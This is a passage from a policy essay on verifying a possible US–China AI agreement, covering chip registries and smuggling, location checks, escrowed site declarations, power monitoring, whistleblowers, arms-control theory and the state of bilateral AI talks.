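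All this access depends on the company's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A treaty could make testing compulsory, but it couldn't easily get companies to trust a rival state's evaluators as much as they trust METR. Anthropic usually withholds its model architecture even from METR, because METR's staff may also work for other AI companies. That concern would be stronger with an inspector from a rival government, who would already be working for a competitor.

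## Finding undeclared chips and undeclared computing

Evaluators who work inside a company can check only that company. Re-run calculations, zero-knowledge proofs and hashed traffic likewise cover only the sites where they are used. If a state declares 50 data centres and hides one more, every proof about the 50 can be valid while the state violates the treaty in the hidden one.

To rule out a hidden site, the verifier has to compare the chips a state declares with the chips it owns. This requires a full count of the state's chips, including those used by its armed forces and intelligence services, and some idea of where they are. A company can prove facts about a training run while keeping the model secret, but the chip count is often the very information a state wants to hide.

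### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Advanced AI chips are easier to count than most goods because few factories can make them. A registry would list each chip's serial number and owner when it left the factory, then record every sale until it was scrapped. Factory inspections could confirm the production figures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes such inspections among ten ways to detect violations. The number of chips made so far, minus those scrapped or exported, should then equal the number at declared sites.

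The count has to be very accurate. Nvidia shipped roughly four million data-centre chips in 2023, so a 1% error would be 40,000 chips. That many H100s running at full speed could do 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Today's records are nowhere near that good. A chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a customer, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider it unfeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer but not how many are still there. In a recent case described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese manufacturer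 Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025.

According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, one senator's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At about $30,000 a chip, a $100 million deal would buy about 3,300 chips, and eight would buy about 27,000.

Visits to data centres help, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved filling the racks with dummy servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and having one defendant pose as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works.

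Another proposed test needs no visit. The verifier picks a few serial numbers at random and asks the owner to send back those chips at short notice. An owner who has sold them can't do this. A returned chip would reveal little about its past work, because its main memory loses its contents without power.

### Looking for the building

Missing chips still need electricity and cooling to run. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, enough to spot cooling units and equipment deliveries, while infrared cameras can detect the heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. These methods don't require the inspected state's consent, and the images reveal nothing about models or data.

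A state could hardly hide a site with a million H100s. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and cooling is included, so the site would need 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. But the 10,000 H100s that could do 10^26 FLOP in four months would be easier to hide, because they would need only 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories use. The state could also put them underground, pump the heat into a lake or the sea, or build next to a power station to avoid a new power line that would reveal the site.

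Customs and bank records can narrow the search by showing which regions import far more chips than their declared sites need. But shell companies can disguise the purchases, and chips that a country makes itself don't appear in import records.

### How far away a chip can be

Chips connected to a network can help show where they are. The verifier sets up a landmark server at a known location, and the server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the delay.

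Light travels about 200 km through glass fibre in a millisecond. If a signal's round trip to a chip takes 2 milliseconds, it travels for at most 1 millisecond each way on average, so the chip is at most about 200 km away by cable. The straight-line distance is usually shorter because cables take detours. A careful verifier would allow 300 km, since a cheater could build a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

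Busy networks and slow chips only lengthen the delay, which makes a chip seem further away than it is. An owner therefore can't make a chip seem closer than it is, only further away. For example, Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would take at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur by fibre, or 25 by radio.

Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this on a rented chip. The measurements were consistent with the chip's real location and ruled out nine of 11 false locations.

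#### When the wrong chip answers

The delay shows where the reply came from, but the verifier also needs to know that the right chip sent it. Someone who extracted the chip's private key could leave a decoy near the server and move the real chip abroad. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Its program makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and their order of arrival varies from chip to chip. The verifier records each chip's results for many random seeds before the sale, then uses an unused seed from that set for every check so that the owner can't replay an old answer.

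In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. A registry would have to distinguish millions of chips, after years of use and at different temperatures.

Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner who found a way to speed up the program could move the chip and still answer on time.

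A location check also works only on chips that respond to it. The operator of a hidden data centre would disconnect its chips, so the verifier would see only that some registered chips had stopped responding. Chips in warehouses or on military networks with no outside connection do not respond either. The verifier therefore needs a registry to know which chips are missing, and other evidence to find out why.

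IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system would reveal where a chip is but not what it is computing, though for a military site even the location may be too sensitive to share.

### What Nvidia and Congress have done

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is close to a location feature. It is a free program that owners install on their servers. According to Nvidia's May 2026 description, it sends data on power, temperature, use and faults to the company's cloud service, along with signed reports that the chips are genuine. Only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips can produce these signed reports, so H100s and H200s can't.

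The description doesn't mention measuring delays, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, reports that the software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communication between the customer's computers and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes the accuracy as similar to that of looking up an internet address, which usually gets the country right but often not the city.

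On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the program to verify the location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA says the program covers more than 100,000 chips, which is under 3% of the number it shipped in 2023 alone. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing TechCrunch, notes that the program can't identify smuggled chips by itself. TechCrunch also reported that no data goes directly to NVIDIA, which is hard to reconcile with the company's description in May.

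American law may soon require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to set this requirement. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) allowed regular audits or certificates from American operators instead of delay checks, so chipmakers might not have to build anything into their chips.

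In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that owners could easily fake some kinds of location data and that a tracking mechanism could make the chips less secure.

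The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in early December 2026 it had not yet passed this one, so the Act was not law.

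Even if enacted, it would apply only to American exports. It would help the United States find chips in other countries, but it would give China no information about chips in the United States and would not cover chips made by Huawei. A treaty would need checks that work in both directions.

### Committing to a list of sites

A state may be willing to declare its sites but not to show a rival where they all are. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a cryptographic escrow for the same problem with nuclear warheads. Under their scheme, the state commits to a complete declaration at the start and reveals it in stages.

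The state would write one entry for each data centre, listing its coordinates, the number of chips and their serial numbers. It would hash each entry together with a random string, as it would when committing to its number of chips, and give the verifier only the hashes. When the verifier picked an entry, the state would reveal it and its random string, and inspectors would visit the site.

Suppose a state declares 400 sites and 20 of the entries are false. One might claim 5,000 chips for a building that holds 2,000, because the other 3,000 are at a secret site. The verifier opens 50 entries at random. The first is honest with probability 380/400, the next with probability 379/399, and so on, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is

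P = 1 − (380/400 × 379/399 × … × 331/351) ≈ 0.94

The other 350 sites stay secret. Fewer false entries are much harder to find:

| False entries among the 400 | Chance that opening 50 finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 94% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 1 | 12.5% |

A state that moved all its missing chips out of a single large site would therefore probably go undetected. The verifier could improve its chances by asking the state to sort the sites by size and opening more of the large ones, but this would reveal how many large sites there are. Even without sorting, a rival could estimate the country's total from the 50 open entries.

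Opening entries at random can't expose a site that the state left off the list. But the escrow makes other evidence more useful. If a satellite image shows a suspicious building, the verifier can give its coordinates and ask the state to open the matching entry. If there is no such entry, the state must either let inspectors in to see what the building is or refuse and look guilty. It can't add the site to the list after being asked. Asking reveals to the state which buildings the verifier has noticed, so the verifier might also ask about some harmless ones.

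Both sides have to trust the hash function and the inspectors, but neither needs to trust the other's chips. The mathematics is standard, and settling it would probably take much less time than deciding what counts as a site and who may visit it.

### Power meters and slow links

At a known data centre, the verifier may only want to know whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' queries (inference). A power meter could provide evidence of this without reading any data. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. Power use for inference tends to follow customer demand, which peaks during the day.

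Wasil and colleagues think a site's energy use could also give a reasonable estimate of its total FLOP, though perhaps only good enough to catch large violations. Baker and colleagues outline a stricter method. Trusted computers would re-run samples of the declared jobs. The verifier would also estimate the total computing from the meter readings and check that the declared jobs add up to it.

The weak point is that the same job can take more or less chip time depending on how efficiently it runs. If the prover reports that a training run used 30% of the chips' top speed when 40% was possible, it could have finished the run in three-quarters of the reported time and used the rest for something else. According to Baker and colleagues, predicting the best possible speed and the power use that goes with it is an unsolved problem.

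No published test appears to show how reliably a meter can distinguish training from inference in a large data centre. Lucid Computing aims to estimate the computing done by two servers to within 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000. A prover could also run pointless calculations while the chips wait for one another, which would smooth out the pattern but use some extra electricity. Reinforcement learning may look like inference anyway, because it consists largely of generating answers.

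Meters leak some information too. They would show how busy a company's service was from hour to hour, and a sudden rise in readings at a military site could reveal new activity there.

Limits on the links between chips make training impractically slow, though they don't detect it. Suppose a treaty allows groups of chips to exchange data at only one gigabit a second, and each group is too small to train a forbidden model alone. A model's answer of 600 tokens, with 200 bytes of formatting for each token, would cross the link in about a millisecond. In ordinary training, the groups have to exchange an update for every weight after each step. For a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 800 gigabytes, which would take almost two hours to send, whereas a whole step might take ten seconds without the limit.

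Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing what passes through them. They would have to make sure that nobody added a cable after they left.

### Insiders and spies

A hidden data centre needs builders, engineers and people to use its results, and any of them might talk. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of these layers requires access to a model or a chip, and states could start using them before any of the new hardware exists.

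A verifier is more likely to learn of a secret site when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. These calculations assume that people decide independently, but a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

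Financial rewards and legal protection can make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch settled a case for $415 million. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling, but the bill still needs the House's approval.

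A reward is much less useful to someone who can't contact the verifier or who faces prison for treason. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that talking to an inspector doesn't single anyone out. Interviewers can also look for contradictions between accounts. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help but warn that governments could abuse them.

Whistleblowers and interviewees can reveal far more than the treaty requires. An engineer who reports a secret training run, for example, also knows how it works. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblowing to be private and narrow in scope. Interviewers could keep to agreed questions about sites and chips, with a representative of the inspected state in the room, but the interviewee might then be afraid to answer honestly.

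Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared chips and computing without permission. But other countries have trouble checking their claims, and an agency may not want to show its evidence because that could expose a source. It could instead share the coordinates of a suspicious building, and the escrow would provide a way to test the claim without revealing its source.

### Scattered, smaller and older chips

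All these methods work best against one large site full of new chips, and a state hiding its computing could avoid having one. Some training methods let separate groups of chips work for hundreds of steps before they exchange updates. If the groups in the example exchanged updates every 500 steps, they would have 83 minutes between exchanges. Sending the 800 gigabytes would still take 107 minutes, but compressing each weight's update from 16 bits to 4 would cut that to 27 minutes. The limit on the links would then no longer stop the run, although the resulting model might be somewhat worse. A treaty could set a lower limit, but that would risk slowing legal work.

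A state could use the same methods to split a hidden training run among several buildings. If it spread 10,000 H100s across 20 sites, each site would hold 500 chips and use about 0.7 megawatts, which satellites would be unlikely to detect. But the state would also need more buildings, staff and purchases, so informants and financial records might become more useful.

Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a cheater needs. If the computing required for a given level of ability halved every year, a run that took 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years. The states could lower the FLOP limit to keep up, but each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection and shrink the permitted error in the chip count.

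Older chips would be a problem mainly at the start of a treaty. Millions have already been sold without being tracked in a registry, and many can't produce a cryptographically signed report of their location. The first declaration would have to rely on sales records, inspections and what owners chose to report. If every new chip were registered, the unregistered ones would matter less as they wore out and became outdated, unless training efficiency improved faster than the old chips declined.

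A state can also use chips outside its borders. Some Chinese companies rent computing from data centres in Southeast Asia, and in November 2026 the United States introduced rules to restrict this. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A treaty that counted only the chips on each side's territory would miss chips rented abroad, so cloud companies in other countries would have to report large customers, whose names they normally keep confidential.

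## A United States–China agreement to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, describes a test case in which the United States and China each promise to declare any training run above an agreed number of FLOP before it starts, and neither allows an undeclared or unmonitored run of that size. To keep the case simple, Daley leaves out the other countries that rent out chips.

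The agreement lets each side train models as large as it likes, provided the other knows. Daley considers warning a weaker bargain than a limit, but a state that can see what its rival is doing has less need to prepare for the worst. The bargain appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. By agreeing, a state that was ahead and did expect this would give up its best chance to secure a permanent lead. Daley assumes that both governments want warning but doesn't try to prove it.

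### Six months of training and five odd days

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and an American company plans a run three times that size on 50,000 H100s. (All the numbers here are invented except the speed of the chips.) At 40% of top speed, the chips do about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the run takes nearly six months. The company reports its plan to the US government, because American law binds the company. The government then passes the declaration to a technical secretariat that the United States and China run together.

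During the run, the company keeps records that would show any later change. The secretariat receives a short list of agreed facts about how the company uses its chips and compares these facts with the chip register and other evidence, such as power readings.

In the tenth week, the company reports that a network fault has stopped training for five days. The power meter shows that the chips were in heavy use the whole time. In five days they could have done about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work, less than a tenth of the threshold. That alone breaks no rule, but 58 such days would be enough for a secret run that reaches the threshold.

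The company says it used the chips to answer customers' queries. This is plausible, because inference depends much less than training on the links between chips. The secretariat asks for proof under managed access, which lets the company hide anything irrelevant to the question. The company might re-run a sample of its answers to customers in a checking room, or show inspectors the broken network equipment.

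The secretariat then issues a finding on whether the evidence supports the explanation, contradicts it or is inconclusive. Daley wants the two states to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Speed also matters, because the secretariat can't give warning of a forbidden run if it discovers the run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

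### Monitoring with a floor and a ceiling

The company in this example broke no rule, but the secretariat still learned when the company's network failed and what it did with its spare chips. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because of this kind of exposure, since the access that lets inspectors confirm compliance also reveals a state's weaknesses. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't explain why states don't remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

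In their model, one state might secretly arm while the other watches. Leaving out a factor for how much states discount the future, honesty pays if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding instead of facing punishment, and k is the cost of trying.

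Suppose λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, in invented units. The right side is then 7, so the bracket must be at least 0.7 and τ at least 0.625. The state will therefore cheat unless monitoring detects about 63% of attempts in each period.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring a deal can allow, because more openness gives the watching state more information that it could use in a war or an arms race. Past some point, that state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If that point is τ = 0.8, any level of monitoring between 0.625 and 0.8 would work. If it is 0.5, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one. Without this limit, the states could always make a deal possible by raising τ, however tempting it was to cheat.

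One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this interpretation contributed to the 2003 war.

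The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles went better. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Like that sensor, zero-knowledge proofs, checking rooms and hashed traffic for AI are meant to raise τ without reaching the ceiling.

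An AI treaty would still have a high floor. In the model, both sides know at once when secret arming has succeeded, so a cheating state loses its reward by then at the latest. But a state could keep a finished AI model secret for months. If success no longer reveals the cheating, the first λ drops out of the formula, and the required τ in the example rises from 0.625 to 0.875. No deal is then possible, because the ceiling is 0.8.

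States may also accept only limited monitoring. Daley expects monitors to learn how quickly a state can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. In the 1930s, Britain resisted arms inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and its safety depended on keeping that secret. A country short of working chips would have the same reason to refuse inspections.

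### Where AI data centres fall

The height of the floor and the ceiling depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. The second matters because an inspector who examines something found everywhere will also see what surrounds it. They studied 24 technologies and found this pattern:

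| | Few uses | Woven into the armed forces or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Best prospects: long-range missiles since the 1970s | Agreements with limited inspection: warships, aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements: drones, cyber weapons |

AI data centres seem to belong in the dead zone, because the same racks can serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

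However, the evidence applies to them only by analogy. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that are only parts of weapons, such as microprocessors. They note that most of the technologies they excluded would have looked like further failures, but that states had little to gain from limiting them. The secretariat in Daley's example treaty also has an easier task than determining whether a site is military. It has to distinguish a huge training run from other computing, whoever is doing it.

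A technology can also leave the dead zone. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets mattered too, because by the 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges and looked nothing like civilian space launchers. Governments that want an AI treaty should invest in better sensors if satellites made the difference, or change the data centres if the rockets did. For example, companies could do their largest training runs at sites with no customers or military work. An inspector would then learn little about anything else, and any other use of the site would be easy to notice. But expensive chips might sit idle between runs.

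### What daily yes-or-no answers give away

Suppose the inspected side gives one yes-or-no answer a day on whether each declared run has passed 10^26 FLOP. If the answer changes from no to yes on day 40, the chips must have averaged 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. That would take at least 29,000 H100s at full speed, or about 73,000 at 40% of full speed. The rival can therefore estimate the number of chips, even though the reports don't include it. If the next run at the same site passes the threshold after 25 days, the rival also knows that the site has become 60% faster.

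Daley warns that a series of such reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and that gaps and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. The rival can combine the reports with satellite images, power-use data, job advertisements and published research. It can also store them and analyse them again in five years with better AI, so the inspected side has to guess what future analysis could reveal.

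Quarterly reports would reveal less about a run's timing, because the rival would know only that the run passed the threshold at some point in the past 90 days. But the treaty is meant to give warning, and a 40-day run could be over before the next report. The interval between reports must therefore be long enough to obscure the timing but short enough to give warning.

To remedy this, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system would have to separate the answer from everything else, and the inspected side would have to be able to check for itself what the system had collected and what the secretariat had kept and passed on. This extends an idea in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) that a state needs "demonstrable control" over the information it gives up. A camera that can only take blurred pictures gives the state more control than a sharp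 one whose owner promises not to zoom in. States have reason to be suspicious, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff.

The inspected side could receive a copy of everything that leaves its site, as in Cankaya's gateway design. Before the treaty began, skilled analysts could also try to work out a company's secrets from a year of trial reports. Retention is harder to control because copies of deleted reports, like copies of deleted models, may survive. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that filterability would hold up against a state.

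### A false alarm every three days

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a cheat but never wrongly flags an honest state. Real checks can produce false alarms. Suppose the secretariat checks 3,000 records a day and faulty equipment makes one honest record in 10,000 fail. This would produce 3,000 × 0.0001 × 365, or about 110, false alarms a year. If every failed check ended the treaty, as a detected violation does in the model, the treaty would have an 88% chance of collapsing in its first week.

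A better rule would count the alarms. If faults occur independently and every falsified record fails its check, the weekly numbers look like this:

| Falsified records | Expected alarms a week | Chance of ten or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.007% |
| One in 10,000 | 4.2 | 1.1% |
| One in 1,000 | 23.1 | 99.9% |

If the secretariat treated only ten or more alarms in a week as serious, an honest state would reach that threshold about once in 280 years. A state that falsified one record in every thousand would reach it almost immediately. The cheating state in the middle row would usually stay below ten, but it would set off about 220 alarms a year, compared with 110 for an honest state, and that difference is too large to be chance.

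Real faults are not independent, though. One bad batch of network cards could cause 50 failures in an afternoon. The secretariat also has to know the normal fault rate, and the inspected side has a reason to exaggerate it. If the inspected side persuaded the secretariat that one honest record in 1,000 fails, 21 alarms a week would look normal. The two sides would have to measure the rate together before the treaty began, and again whenever the equipment changed.

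Graded disclosure could help to separate faults from cheating. The inspected side would reveal a little more at each step and stop once it had explained the alarm:

1. The checking room repeats the failed check on other hardware. This reveals nothing new and clears up errors in the check itself.
2. The company gives the time of the failure, the chip's serial number and any error code.
3. The checking room re-runs other work from the same chip, and other parts of the same job from different chips. A broken chip makes errors whatever it is working on, whereas a false record is more likely to belong to a false job.
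4. Inspectors visit the site under managed access and examine the chip.

If each of the first three steps resolved 90% of the alarms that reached it, 110 alarms a year would lead to about one visit every nine years.

A company that cheats carefully would try to make its false records look like errors from one unreliable chip and then throw the chip away, so companies would have to keep broken parts. The other side could also abuse the steps by rejecting good explanations in order to see more. Proving that a record is false doesn't show who was responsible. The company may have hidden the run from its own government, or several companies may each have done a part that looked legal, so the treaty would have to specify when a state is responsible for what its companies do.

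### Three inspections or seven

These calculations give the expected number of alarms, but the two governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. The same question helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union.

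TIME's *World test ban chronology* records how many inspections a year each side proposed. In August 1960, the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union three. In November 1961, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and accused the West of wanting to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963, the Americans had lowered their number to seven, and the Soviets were again discussing two or three. That April, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the United States and Britain were believed to have offered 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

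Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year (an invented figure) and one was a secret test. Inspecting three at random would find the test 6% of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 14% of the time. If five of the tremors were tests, three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seven inspections are clearly better, but there is no seismological basis for deciding that 55% is enough and 28% is too little.

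An American background paper, *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, objected that the Soviet quota rested on "a purely political decision". The American numbers were political too. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections it needed. Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that officials had considered falling back to five or six inspections.

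Wiesner also looked for inspections that would reveal fewer Soviet secrets. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, which had no important military bases. He suggested accepting three inspections a year for the whole country and adding two for the islands alone, which he thought would deter cheating about as well as five inspections that could take place anywhere in the country.

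An AI treaty could likewise put most of its checks at commercial sites. But computing, unlike earthquakes, can be moved, so a state that knew its military data centres would get fewer checks could do its secret training there.

On 15 July 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told Western negotiators that he would allow no inspections. The treaty signed later that year banned the tests that governments could detect from outside the testing country and left underground tests legal, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict.

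Daley expects similar arguments about how large an undeclared run the secretariat must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. That would have been difficult, and nobody could be sure how well it would work. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise cite every imaginable trick and demand more access to rule it out. More access would make the inspected side more afraid of spying, so it would release less, which would create more doubt. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides test the tricks under conditions agreed in advance and publish its conclusions without the methods. He expects this to slow the cycle but not end it.

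### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The two governments are far from choosing such numbers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says they held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American government changed. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

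In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls them the AI Dialogue. The passages from the two announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't mention verification.

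US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a November speech. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Pacific leaders were to meet on 18–19 November. Neither account of the speech mentions verification. Shared testing methods could still help later, because the two sides would need to agree on what a test result means before they could check one.

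Neither country has a clearly empowered evaluator of AI models, which Asia Society sees as a practical obstacle that more trust would not remove. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much of the government's expertise in testing models but can't decide whether companies release them, while the agencies with more power know less about testing. Asia Society therefore expects at least a year or two of work on several smaller arrangements rather than a single treaty. A joint secretariat like the one in Daley's example would need a capable agency in each country to supply its records, and neither has such an agency yet.

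### Supporters, doubters and money for research

Researchers have gone further than the governments, although their paper doesn't commit either government to anything. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US–Chinese paper published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each side could check. They group the methods for checking into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and call for research that both countries can trust. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

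The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to start building the tools. Its report responds to a letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for ways to "pace", or deliberately control the speed of, automated AI research. IFP proposes:

- a verification consortium led by CAISI and industry, which would set up test sites and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre
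- research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation
- prize competitions with philanthropic funding
- ways for intelligence agencies to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation
- use of the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures

It also calls for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, though that would cover all of the centre's work. Summarising the proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but they think verification is worth preparing so that pacing is an option.

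Supporters of pacing are less hesitant. The Center for American Progress argues that efforts to control AI are mainly short of time, and that the United States and China could create more of it together. Amodo, which has a commercial interest, says that verification tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. At the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) argues that there will never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 is much better than 2024. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, by his colleague Sheehan (2026), recommends a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel".

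American sceptics distrust China, the method of verification or their own government's willingness to act on violations. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and wants narrow talks backed by tighter export controls. The think tank NIPP calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over chips, energy and talent. This objection has less force against an agreement that only requires warning of large training runs, although the secretariat would still have to count chips. In another paper, NIPP (2026) argues that Washington tends to avoid acting on violations to keep the arms-control process alive. Better monitoring can't solve that problem, because detecting a violation has no deterrent effect if the government doesn't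 respond.

IFP's recommendations could give Chinese sceptics reasons for doubt. Alongside cooperation on verification, IFP recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more intelligence work on foreign AI, and extending the American lead. A chip register that reassured American officials would also show them where those controls harm China most.

Joint research can begin before any of this is settled. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. He thinks AI is changing too quickly for a programme that long and recommends short rounds of testing instead, starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.
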